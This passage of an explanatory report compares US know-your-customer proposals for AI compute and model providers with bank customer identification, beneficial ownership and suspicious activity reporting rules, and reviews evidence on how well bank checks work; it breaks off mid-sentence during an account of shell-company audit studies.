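# Know-your-customer rules for AI: the US proposals of 2023 and 2024 compared with bank regulation

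## What know-your-customer rules are and where they could apply in AI

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to find out who its customers are, check their identities and judge the risk they pose. They come from banking, where governments use them against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In 2023 and 2024, US officials, legislators, companies and researchers proposed extending them to two kinds of AI business, compute providers and model providers. Compute providers rent out the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and model providers sell access to finished models.

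Know-your-customer rules cover several duties, and a scheme can include only some of them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an early proposal for AI, lists six duties of US banks: run a customer identification program, assess risks, examine high-risk customers more closely, find out who owns a corporate customer, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. Comparison with AI companies is easier if these are grouped into four jobs: identify the customer, verify the identity, watch what the customer does, and report or refuse.

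A business identifies a customer by asking for a name, an address and similar details. If the customer is a company, the business also asks for its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The business verifies the answers by checking them against an independent source, such as a passport or a company register. US bank rules require a written procedure for both steps, called a customer identification program (CIP). The Commerce Department kept that name when it proposed the same requirement for cloud companies.

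Cloud companies mostly identified customers without verifying their identities. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 what they collected before opening an account, commenters described no standard set of data. The normal minimum was an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the cloud rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of Commerce that also runs export controls. Anyone can open an email account under any name, so this minimum gave companies a little identifying information but hardly any verification of it.

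To notice unusual activity, a business needs to know what to expect from a customer. A bank that knows its customer runs a bakery, for example, can notice when large transfers from abroad start to arrive. Customer due diligence means finding out what a customer does, who owns it and what activity to expect, though some writers on AI use the phrase for the whole subject of know-your-customer rules. When something looks wrong, the business can refuse the customer, close the account or tell the authorities. A US bank tells the authorities by filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the Treasury.

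### Four points at which someone could check

In AI, compute means computing power and the infrastructure that supplies it. Developers need it to train a model, which learns from data by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers called weights. They need it again each time the finished model answers a request, which is called inference. Egan and Heim estimate that training compute has grown 55 million-fold since 2010. Most developers cannot afford to build data centres on that scale, so they rent compute.

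A start-up outside the United States might rent chips from an American cloud company and use them to train a language model. It might then sell access to the model through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model without having a copy of it. Someone could check a customer at four points in this chain.

The earliest point where the rules could apply is the sale of the chips. The seller, either a chip designer such as Nvidia or a distributor, checks the customer, which is the cloud company. The seller can see who is ordering, how many chips they want, and where the chips are going. Export law also gives the seller reason to ask who owns the buyer. Under Commerce guidance of May 2026, the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries, wherever they operate, of companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, including China.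 The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the guidance in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Sellers cannot see what happens to chips after delivery. Nobody can recall an exported chip, as Egan and Heim point out, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. The Commerce Department has tried to address this by passing the KYC duty on to the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. One of the conditions in the Federal Register text is that the recipient run "rigorous" KYC procedures of its own to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

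Next comes the rental of compute, where the cloud company checks the start-up. US policy papers call the product infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the executive order that began the American effort, defines it as rented processing, storage or networks on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". The customer decides what runs, and the provider has a limited view of it. It does know how much the customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into arithmetic. Suppose the start-up rents 2,000 chips for 60 days, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second:

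2,000 chips × 1,440 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That is an upper limit, since chips seldom run at their rated speed, but it is enough to tell a large training run from a small one. The provider also knows the type of chip and how the customer wants the chips networked. Both tend to differ between training and inference, though Egan and Heim concede that it is not always clear which is happening. The provider does not see the customer's code or data, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to do so. A customer's statement about its purpose is also hard to verify.

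A cloud company provides computing power only temporarily and can restrict it or shut it off at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after a sale. Heim and Egan make this their main argument for treating rental differently from sale in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a comment on export policy.

The third point is access to a finished model through an app or an API. Here the model provider, which in the example is the start-up itself, does the checking. Unlike a compute provider, it can see what people ask the model and what the model answers. Anthropic, for instance, monitors use of Fable 5 to detect and shut down attacks and requires 30-day retention of customer data, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

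However, an AI company cannot tell from a request alone who is making it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a search for security holes at a bank. A genuine security firm would want to find the holes so that the bank can close them, while an unknown group in North Korea would want to exploit them, and both could type nearly the same request. BlueDot Impact therefore lists several checks: an ID document or photograph, questions about intended use, a risk profile for the customer, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and reports to law enforcement. It also notes that these checks would reduce privacy, since some people treat a chatbot as a therapist and their verified names would be attached to what they tell it.

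The last point where customers could be identified is the download of model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately. The developer or the website that hosts the file could ask for identification before the download, and would see an account and an internet address. It would not see how the model is used afterward, and it could not cut off access, because the file can be copied.

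The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, placed an export control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. It did not cover weights that a developer had already published. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the control in November 2026.

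### Training and use

Proposals to check who trains an AI model and proposals to check who uses one are often both called KYC, but they apply to different people.

Suppose first that the start-up is a front for a foreign military laboratory. A cloud company that asks for the beneficial owner and verifies the answer might discover this before the training run begins. Checks on the start-up's own customers would not reveal it, because they may all be ordinary users such as translators and accountants.

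Now suppose that the start-up is honest, but one of its customers has paid with a stolen card and is using the model to write malware. The cloud company may have complete records of the start-up's directors, owners and chip-hours but know nothing about this customer, who never opened an account with it. Only the start-up can see the requests, and a US rule for American model providers might not apply to a foreign one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should have legal obligations connected with the deployment of AI as well as its development, which would give a regulator some influence over the start-up through its supplier. Even then, the cloud company could press the start-up to check its customers but could not check them itself.

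If the start-up publishes its model's weights, the check on use no longer covers anyone who downloads them. The check on training still applies, but only to the start-up.

Most of the American proposals of 2023 and 2024 concern the rental of compute. Egan and Heim say that they address development and leave large-scale deployment for later work. The 2021 order concerns accounts on which customers run software of their own choice, a description that is hard to apply to a person who sends requests to a finished model. The best-known of these plans would therefore have identified a start-up that rents compute, but not someone who uses a finished model to write malware.

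### The harms the proposals aimed at

*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) identifies three separate problems behind the Commerce proposal: foreign hacking from US servers, evasion of chip export controls, and the dangers of advanced AI models.

Hacking is the oldest of these and need not involve AI. The 2021 order describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before investigators can get information through legal process. Resellers, which buy cloud services and sell them on, make the hackers even harder to trace. The order came weeks after the discovery of the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, in part by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed.

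The export problem arose because the chip controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the controls a year later. Calling such rental "evasion" is slightly loose, since Egan and Heim found no restriction on remote use when they wrote. Nobody had a duty to detect it either. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* cites Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became public only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. American companies were the obvious place for a check because, by Allison and Triolo's figures, Amazon, Microsoft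 and Google held about two-thirds of a world market for rented infrastructure worth roughly $180 billion.

The worry about dangerous capabilities is that a sufficiently able model could help people without expertise design biological weapons, or could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks automatically. Egan and Heim proposed checks above a threshold of training compute, to catch the few developers working at that level. They acknowledged that the threshold would miss some smaller, specialised models that already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

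These problems call for different checks. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so checks help only if they cover small accounts as well as large ones. A company trying to evade the chip controls has to rent in bulk, which makes it easy to find by volume, but the account may be in the name of a subsidiary or reseller. Someone misusing a finished model may need only an API account, and in that case identity checks on people who rent chips would miss them.

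### Chronology

- 19 January 2021: President Trump signs Executive Order 13984, the White House order that directs Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.
- 24 September 2021: Commerce asks the public how to carry out the order and, by the Bureau of Industry and Security's count, receives 21 comments.
- 7 October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security releases export controls on advanced AI chips, which it tightens in October 2023.
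- October 2023: Egan and Heim publish their proposal for compute providers.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which adds a duty to report foreign customers' large training runs.
- 29 January 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its proposed cloud rule, with comments due by 29 April.
- 15 January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with its control on closed model weights.
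- 20 January 2025: President Trump, back in office, revokes Executive Order 14110.
- March 2025: a policy database entry, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the 2024 cloud rule as proposed and not enacted.
- May 2025: Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster recount.
- 15 January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security opens some chip exports to China to case-by-case review, with KYC duties for the recipient.
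- 31 May 2026: Commerce confirms that the chip licence requirement follows the location of the parent company's headquarters, according to Crowell & Moring.
- 12 June 2026: the government orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and the company switches them off for everyone.
- 30 June 2026: Commerce lifts those restrictions, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
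- 19 November 2026: a Commerce rule takes effect that requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that give Chinese-owned companies "significant" remote computing power; Morrison Foerster note that comments stay open until 19 January 2027.

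## How US banks check customers and report suspicions

American banks' know-your-customer duties come mainly from two statutes and one regulation. The oldest, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, lets the Treasury require financial institutions to run anti-money-laundering programmes, and to keep records and file reports that have "a high degree of usefulness" in criminal, tax or regulatory matters, according to a government filing on OMB.report. The Treasury has delegated this authority to the director of its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

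Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN even when nothing looks suspicious. FinCEN can lower that threshold for a particular area. In September 2026 it reissued an order requiring money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

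Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Section 326 ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. The Treasury and the bank regulators published a draft rule in July 2002. It left each bank to design its own customer identification program (CIP) to suit its size, location and type of business, and the rule in force still works that way.

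A bank could follow a CIP and confirm that a company existed without knowing who owned it. FinCEN addressed this in May 2016 with the customer due diligence rule, and gave banks two years to comply. The rule added a duty to identify a corporate customer's beneficial owners and verify their identities, as FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains. It also made explicit that banks must understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship and monitor accounts for as long as the relationship lasts.

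The 2016 rule covers banks, credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and some firms in the futures markets. FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Implement GENIUS Act Customer Identification Program Requirements* (2026) would also require a CIP from issuers of payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a fixed value in dollars or another currency. Investment advisers were due to start running anti-money-laundering programmes and reporting suspicious activity, but FinCEN has postponed this until January 2028.

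### Opening an account

Suppose the bakery from the previous section is an American limited liability company and wants a business account. Before opening one, the bank must obtain the company's name, a physical address such as its principal place of business, and its taxpayer identification number. An individual customer must also give a date of birth. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the government's online text of the CIP rule, lists these minimum details. If the bakery is still waiting for its tax number, the bank can open the account after confirming that the company has applied for one. If a foreign business has no such number, the bank must request another government document certifying that the business exists.

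The bank must collect these details before it opens the account, but it can verify them within a reasonable time afterwards. It may use documents, other means, or both. For a company, the documents might be certified articles of incorporation, a business licence or a partnership agreement. For a person, they would normally be an unexpired passport or driver's licence. Without documents, the bank can compare the customer's answers with a public database or a credit agency's records, ask another bank for a reference, or obtain a financial statement. Its written procedures must also cover cases such as a customer who never comes to a branch or who presents a kind of document the staff do not recognise.

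If neither approach verifies a corporate customer's identity, the bank looks at the people with authority over the account, such as those who can sign for it. This part of the CIP rule is older than the beneficial ownership rule and much narrower, because it applies only after ordinary verification has failed.

A bank's procedures must allow it "to form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of each customer, a standard well short of certainty. The bank bases these procedures on its own assessment of risk and has to verify identities only as far as is "reasonable and practicable". Accepting an excellent forgery therefore does not necessarily break the rule, but lacking proper procedures does, even if all the bank's customers are honest.

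A bank's customer identification program (CIP) must cover cases where the bank cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows a customer's true identity. It must specify when the bank will refuse to open an account, what a customer may do with an account while checks continue, when the bank will close the account, and when it will report the matter to the Treasury. A customer whose identity is still unverified may therefore be able to use an account for a while, on terms the bank sets.

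A bank can also rely on another financial institution's checks if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. The other institution must have a federal regulator and be required to run an anti-money-laundering programme. It must also sign a contract promising to certify every year that it has the programme in place and will carry out the checks.

### Finding the owners

The bank now needs the names of the people who own or run the bakery. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines the beneficial owners as everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. That person need not own any of the company. At most four people can own 25 percent each, so a company has between one and five beneficial owners.

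Indirect ownership takes some arithmetic. In an example from FinCEN, two holding companies own the customer between them. Suppose that each owns half of the bakery. Allan has 60 percent of the first holding company and Betty has 40 percent. Betty, Carl and Diane each have a third of the second. Their shares of the bakery are then:

- Allan: 60% × 50% = 30%
- Betty: (40% × 50%) + (33⅓% × 50%) = 36⅔%
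- Carl: 33⅓% × 50% = 16⅔%
- Diane: 33⅓% × 50% = 16⅔%

Allan and Betty are beneficial owners, but the bank has no duty to learn Carl's and Diane's names. If five friends each owned 20 percent of the bakery, the bank would need only the name of whoever ran it. A bank may set a lower threshold for customers it considers risky. It may also decide more names would not help, and instead ask the customer what activity to expect, or watch the account more closely.

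The person who opens the account supplies the names and certifies, to the best of their knowledge, that the information is accurate. That person need not be an owner. The bank then verifies Allan's and Betty's identities, for which a photocopy of a driver's licence can be enough. It does not have to investigate whether they own the bakery, and can take the customer's word for that unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on it. A company may not put forward a nominee, someone who lends their name to hide the real owner, but the company itself is responsible for naming the right person. This reliance on the customer seems to be the weakest point in the procedure, because a dishonest customer supplies the information that the bank needs to detect the dishonesty.

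Many organisations are exempt from the ownership check, mostly because another authority already supervises them. They include companies with shares registered under US securities law, regulated banks and state-regulated insurers. Nonprofit corporations have to name only a person who controls them. If a trust holds 25 percent or more of a company, the trustee counts as the owner, so the bank may never learn who benefits from the trust.

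Congress tried to create an independent source of ownership information. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, targeted anonymous shell companies (Sidley, *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*, 2026). It required companies to report their owners to a FinCEN database. This duty was separate from what a company had to tell its bank, but banks hoped the database would help with their own due diligence (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026).

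The database lost most of its purpose within a few years. In March 2025, FinCEN (2025) issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting, and the final rule followed in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury also announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that FinCEN would delete the data it had already collected about US persons. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and only about their foreign owners.

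Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change, saying it would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. Oregon leads the case. Its Department of Justice calculates that FinCEN has exempted 99.9 percent of businesses (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*). The states argue that FinCEN had no authority to rewrite the act and that deleting the data would break federal record-keeping law. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. The exemption remains in effect while the case continues.

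None of this changes what the bakery has to tell its bank, but FinCEN has reduced how often the bank must ask. Under the 2016 rule, a bank had to identify a company's owners every time the company opened an account. Since 13 February 2026, a bank has had to do so only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it. Banks can still choose to identify the owners at every new account.

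In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the regulation, along with two more contentious changes. Banks could no longer accept a beneficial owner's individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax service gives taxpayer identification numbers to people who cannot get Social Security numbers. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. Both changes follow an executive order by President Trump and apply only to beneficial owners. The FDIC (2026), a bank regulator that also insures deposits, welcomed the proposal, but WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that a later administration, Congress or the states could examine why a bank asked such questions. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

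### Sanctions lists and risk profiles

Under the CIP rule, a bank must check each new customer's name against any federal list of known or suspected terrorists that the Treasury has designated for this purpose. It has a reasonable time after opening the account to do this, unless another law requires it sooner.

Sanctions law is stricter. The Office of Foreign Assets Control, another part of the Treasury, publishes the names of people and companies with whom Americans may not do business. The prohibition applies to everyone in the United States and has no grace period for new accounts, so banks screen both their customers and the payments they process. It also covers any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, counting their shares together. The ownership form's 25 percent threshold can miss these owners. If three sanctioned people each held 20 percent of the bakery, a bank could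 not do business with it, yet none of the three would have to appear on the form.

A bank uses the information it gathers when an account opens to draw up a customer risk profile, which is its baseline for judging later transactions, according to *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (Federal Register, 2016). For the bakery, the baseline might be daily card payments, wages twice a month and regular bills for flour. The profile may include a risk rating, such as low, medium or high, but the rule does not require one.

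Banks usually ask more questions when a customer poses a higher risk. The law requires this for a few kinds of account. Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act covers private banking for wealthy foreigners and accounts that US banks hold for foreign banks. For private banking, the bank must ask about the source of the money and scrutinize senior foreign officials more closely. For most other customers, the bank decides what closer checks to make. It might ask a bakery for invoices, or review its payments every month.

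### From an odd payment to a report

Monitoring continues until the account closes. The bank must update its information about the bakery's owners when ordinary monitoring turns up something relevant to the customer's risk, such as signs that the company has changed hands. It does not have to ask about the owners again at every periodic review.

Suppose the bakery receives $40,000 from a foreign company it has never dealt with, and sends most of it to a third country the next day. The bank's software might flag these transfers, and an employee would then look for an explanation. For instance, the bakery might have sold some ovens and be able to show the invoice.

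If there is no good explanation, the bank has to consider a suspicious activity report (SAR). eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* makes a report compulsory when a transaction, or several added together, involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise money that does;
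- the customer has arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, for example by splitting up cash deposits;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The bakery's payment would most likely fall under the last of these, where the customer's risk profile matters. The same $40,000 might be ordinary for an importer. The bank does not need proof of a crime, or even a firm belief that there was one. The words "has reason to suspect" mean that a bank cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. Banks can also report smaller transactions voluntarily.

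The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) within 30 days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect by then, it can take up to 30 more days to identify one. If a crime such as money laundering is still in progress, the bank must also immediately telephone the police or another appropriate authority. The reporting rule does not require the bank to block the payment or close the account.

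The bank must not tell the bakery about the report. None of its directors, employees or agents may disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal its existence. If someone subpoenas the report for a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. Officials who receive SARs may disclose them only as their duties require. The obvious reason for secrecy is that a suspect who learned of a report could move the money or destroy evidence.

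Banks must keep the report secret but not the facts behind it, though some appear to have been unsure how much they could say. In September 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators issued a joint statement on this, which Morrison Foerster summarise. A bank may ask a customer what a payment was for or where the money came from. It may also explain that it has delayed a payment or closed an account because of possible fraud, but it may not reveal whether it has filed a report.

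Under US law, a bank and its staff are not liable to anyone, including a person wrongly suspected, for making a report or for failing to tell the person named in it. The protection covers voluntary reports as well as compulsory ones, so a bank has little legal reason to hold back when in doubt.

Finally, the bank must keep its records, generally for five years, though the starting date depends on the record. Suppose the bakery opens its account in January 2027, the bank verifies its identity that month, and the account closes in June 2037. The bank must keep the identifying information until June 2042, five years after the account closes. In January 2032, five years after the verification, it can discard its notes on how it verified the company. It must keep each SAR and the supporting documents for five years after filing.

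### Who supervises the banks

SARs from all over the country go to FinCEN, which can look for patterns that no single bank could see. In September 2026, for example, it published an analysis of cryptocurrency investment scams run from overseas. The analysis used 33,904 reports from a little over two years, covering about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity. Police and prosecutors can also search the reports for their own investigations.

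FinCEN leaves most inspections of banks to the federal bank regulators, who coordinate them through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Their examiners work from a shared manual, which includes FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021). They look at the whole anti-money-laundering programme as well as individual accounts. Every bank's programme must include internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer, staff training and procedures for continuing due diligence. The board of directors must approve the programme, and FinCEN can ask for a copy at any time under the bank programme rule in eCFR.

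This system may soon become less strict about small failings. FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), issued in April, separates the design of a programme from its daily operation. If a bank had designed its programme properly, FinCEN would generally act against the bank only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry out the programme. Bank regulators would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before taking significant action, except in urgent cases. Independent auditors would have to use objective criteria and could not substitute their own judgment for the bank's. The proposal would also let banks move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones.

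FinCEN (2026) presents this as the end of a "check-the-box" exercise. The argument has some force, since examiners can count missing forms more easily than they can judge whether a bank is good at noticing criminals. But if regulators interpreted "significant or systemic" leniently, a bank could be free to repeat fairly serious mistakes as long as its written programme looked sound. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for the banks it supervises in July 2026. All of these rules were still proposals in late October.

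Penalties can be large. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its largest penalty against a securities broker under that law. FinCEN had taken action against the firm once before, when the firm paid $14.5 million. Wilful violations can also be crimes, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. State regulators also bring cases. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator announced a $50 million settlement with the Swedish bank Swedbank for withholding information from an investigation. The settlement did not address any failure in the bank's checks on customers.

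Much of the American system follows the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. Its 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism include checking customers and beneficial owners, keeping records for five years, reporting suspicious transactions and banning banks from telling customers about those reports. FATF cannot impose the recommendations, but its members put them into national law and evaluate one another. FATF also publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with those countries.

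In its 2016 evaluation, FATF rated the United States non-compliant with its recommendation on company ownership, largely because the authorities had no reliable way to find out who owned an American company. Congress named compliance with international standards as one purpose of the Corporate Transparency Act, but the August 2026 rule removed the Act's reporting duty for companies formed in the United States.

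## What bank checks have achieved and what they cost

A country can adopt all 40 FATF recommendations and still have as much money laundering as before. To find out whether the rules work, researchers would need to compare how much money criminals launder with how much they would launder without the rules. Researchers cannot observe the first amount because launderers hide it, or the second because the rules are already in place. Official statistics cannot show whether the rules work either, because a rise in detected laundering can mean more crime or better detection.

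Since the system began in 1990, governments have also set no specific, measurable targets for how much crime it should prevent, as Pol (2020) complains in *Anti-money laundering*. Researchers have had to rely on what they can observe, such as the money that authorities seize or how a business responds to a suspicious customer.

### How much criminal money the authorities seize

The best-known estimate comes from Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a study for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They concluded that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2 percent of the money that criminals launder. The calculation is a single division:

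$3.1 billion seized ÷ $1.6 trillion laundered ≈ 0.2%

The $3.1 billion comes from US State Department data for about 2010 and covers seizures in 38 of the 62 countries examined. More than 80 percent was seized in North America, leaving less than $620 million elsewhere. Some governments may have seized very little and others may not have counted what they seized, but the calculation does not distinguish between the two.

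The $1.6 trillion figure is an estimate that Pietschmann and Walker made by pooling earlier estimates. They put criminal proceeds at $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6 percent of world GDP, of which $1.6 trillion was available for laundering through the financial system. Their range for the laundered amount is $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion, which would put the seizure rate between 0.13 and 0.26 percent. The rate would reach 1 percent only if criminals laundered about $310 billion a year, a fifth of the best estimate. Authorities therefore seize very little even if the estimated total is quite far off.

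The UN study's figure for the amount seized looks less reliable. *Europol*, an article by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports that EU member states seized about $8.8 billion in criminal assets in 2020 and 2021, or roughly $4.4 billion a year. That is more than the study's figure for the whole world, but adding it to the older total would raise the share seized to only about 0.5 percent. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, cite estimates between 0.1 and 1.1 percent.

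Pol's own figure is 0.1 percent. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the numbers behind it in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), which are about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion in criminal funds generated each year. The amount intercepted is almost the same as in the UN study, but the rate is half as high because Pol divides by an estimate of all the money criminals make, rather than only the money they launder.

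Pol then compares the $3 billion with compliance costs of more than $300 billion, and concludes that the system costs over a hundred times what it recovers. He concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings not definitive. A bigger problem is that he counts recovered money as the only benefit. A shop may spend more on locks than it recovers from burglars, but the locks are still useful if they keep burglars out. The same objection applies to every seizure rate. A low rate means that authorities take little money from criminals who launder it, but it does not measure how many criminals were deterred or had to use slower and more expensive methods.

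Pietschmann and Walker thought the main purpose of the rules was to let the authorities follow the money and find the crimes behind it, rather than to seize it. They were still troubled by how little criminal money was seized, because police were seizing more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine. They blamed countries that had not properly implemented the rules. Pol thinks that blaming banks for poor implementation is "a convenient fiction" and that the rules' design may be at fault.

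### Whether crime falls when the rules tighten

Fracassi and his co-authors tried to measure deterrence more directly, using FATF's evaluation schedule. FATF evaluates each country about once every ten years, in an order it fixes in advance. Countries make more than 85 percent of their improvements in the three years after an evaluation, so the timing of stricter rules has little to do with how much crime a country has. The researchers compared each country under evaluation with five similar countries that were not, from two years before the evaluation to four years after it.

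Detected money laundering cases rose by 31 percent relative to the comparison countries. The researchers found no measurable change in corruption, fraud, human trafficking, drug prices, overdoses or drug treatment. They warn that this doesn't prove the rules fail, because crime data are noisy, criminals may take more than four years to adapt, and deterrence could lower the number of recorded crimes while better detection raises it. The rise in laundering cases may also partly reflect governments enforcing their existing laws harder while FATF is monitoring them.

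Stricter rules may also move crime elsewhere. Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025) describes a study by Fabrizio Colella, Keith Maskus and Alessandro Peri of such rules in Caribbean tax havens. The rules reduced offshore links, which a study of the Caribbean alone would have counted as a success, but laundering increased inside the United States. Criminal money went into property and front companies with few employees and inflated revenues.

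If the rules made laundering harder, launderers should charge more. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering is declining or "becoming more difficult or expensive". They did find evidence that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. The same measurement problem partly explains the lack of evidence of deterrence, but after more than three decades of ever stricter rules, a large effect would probably have shown up.

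### Researchers who posed as customers

The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman avoided the problem of hidden crime by posing as criminals. In *Global Shell Games*, they tested firms that set up shell companies, which have no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. FATF's rules require the firms that set up these companies to find out who really owns them.

In 2010 and 2011 the researchers invented 21 consultants of various nationalities and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked how much it would cost to form a company and which identity documents the firm wanted. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for none. One firm offered to form a company anonymously for an extra $25.

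The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what made firms more careful:

- **Corruption risk:** Some consultants came from highly corrupt countries and claimed to work in government procurement. Fewer firms replied to them, but those that did were less likely than usual to ask for certified documents.
- **Terrorism risk:** Firms were less likely to reply to customers with possible links to terrorism, and less likely to offer them an anonymous company. Some still did.
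- **A reminder of the rules:** This made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties.
- **Extra money:** When customers offered to pay more to avoid the rules, firms asked for certified documents much less often.

These percentages exclude firms that never answered, which may have been rejecting a suspicious customer or may just have been busy. The researchers think firms rarely rejected customers by ignoring them, because firms that did reply refused risky and harmless customers at similar rates.

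Almost half of the firms were in the United States, which did not license or regulate them, so the experiment partly measured what happens when nobody supervises compliance. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries, and in several countries that regulate these firms, they complied almost every time. This is encouraging because it suggests that businesses will ask for identification if someone licenses them and inspects their files.

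Official ratings were a poor guide to which firms would ask customers for identification. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) compared FATF's country ratings with the replies of 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The ratings for customer checks predicted almost nothing about how firms behaved. The rating for company ownership was a slightly better predictor, but explained less than 4 percent of the variation in firms' behavior.

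The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches to a larger pool of firms. Many countries had tightened their ownership rules since the first experiment. In the preliminary paper *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found no apparent improvement over the decade and suggested that compliance may have worsened.

None of this tested banks, which governments supervise much more closely, so the researchers formed 12 real shell companies and asked for bank accounts on their behalf. They wrote to about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article by ICIJ, another network of investigative journalists. Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled a risk of corruption, and a company and a trust from Pakistan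 signalled a risk of terrorist financing. Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the harmless comparison.

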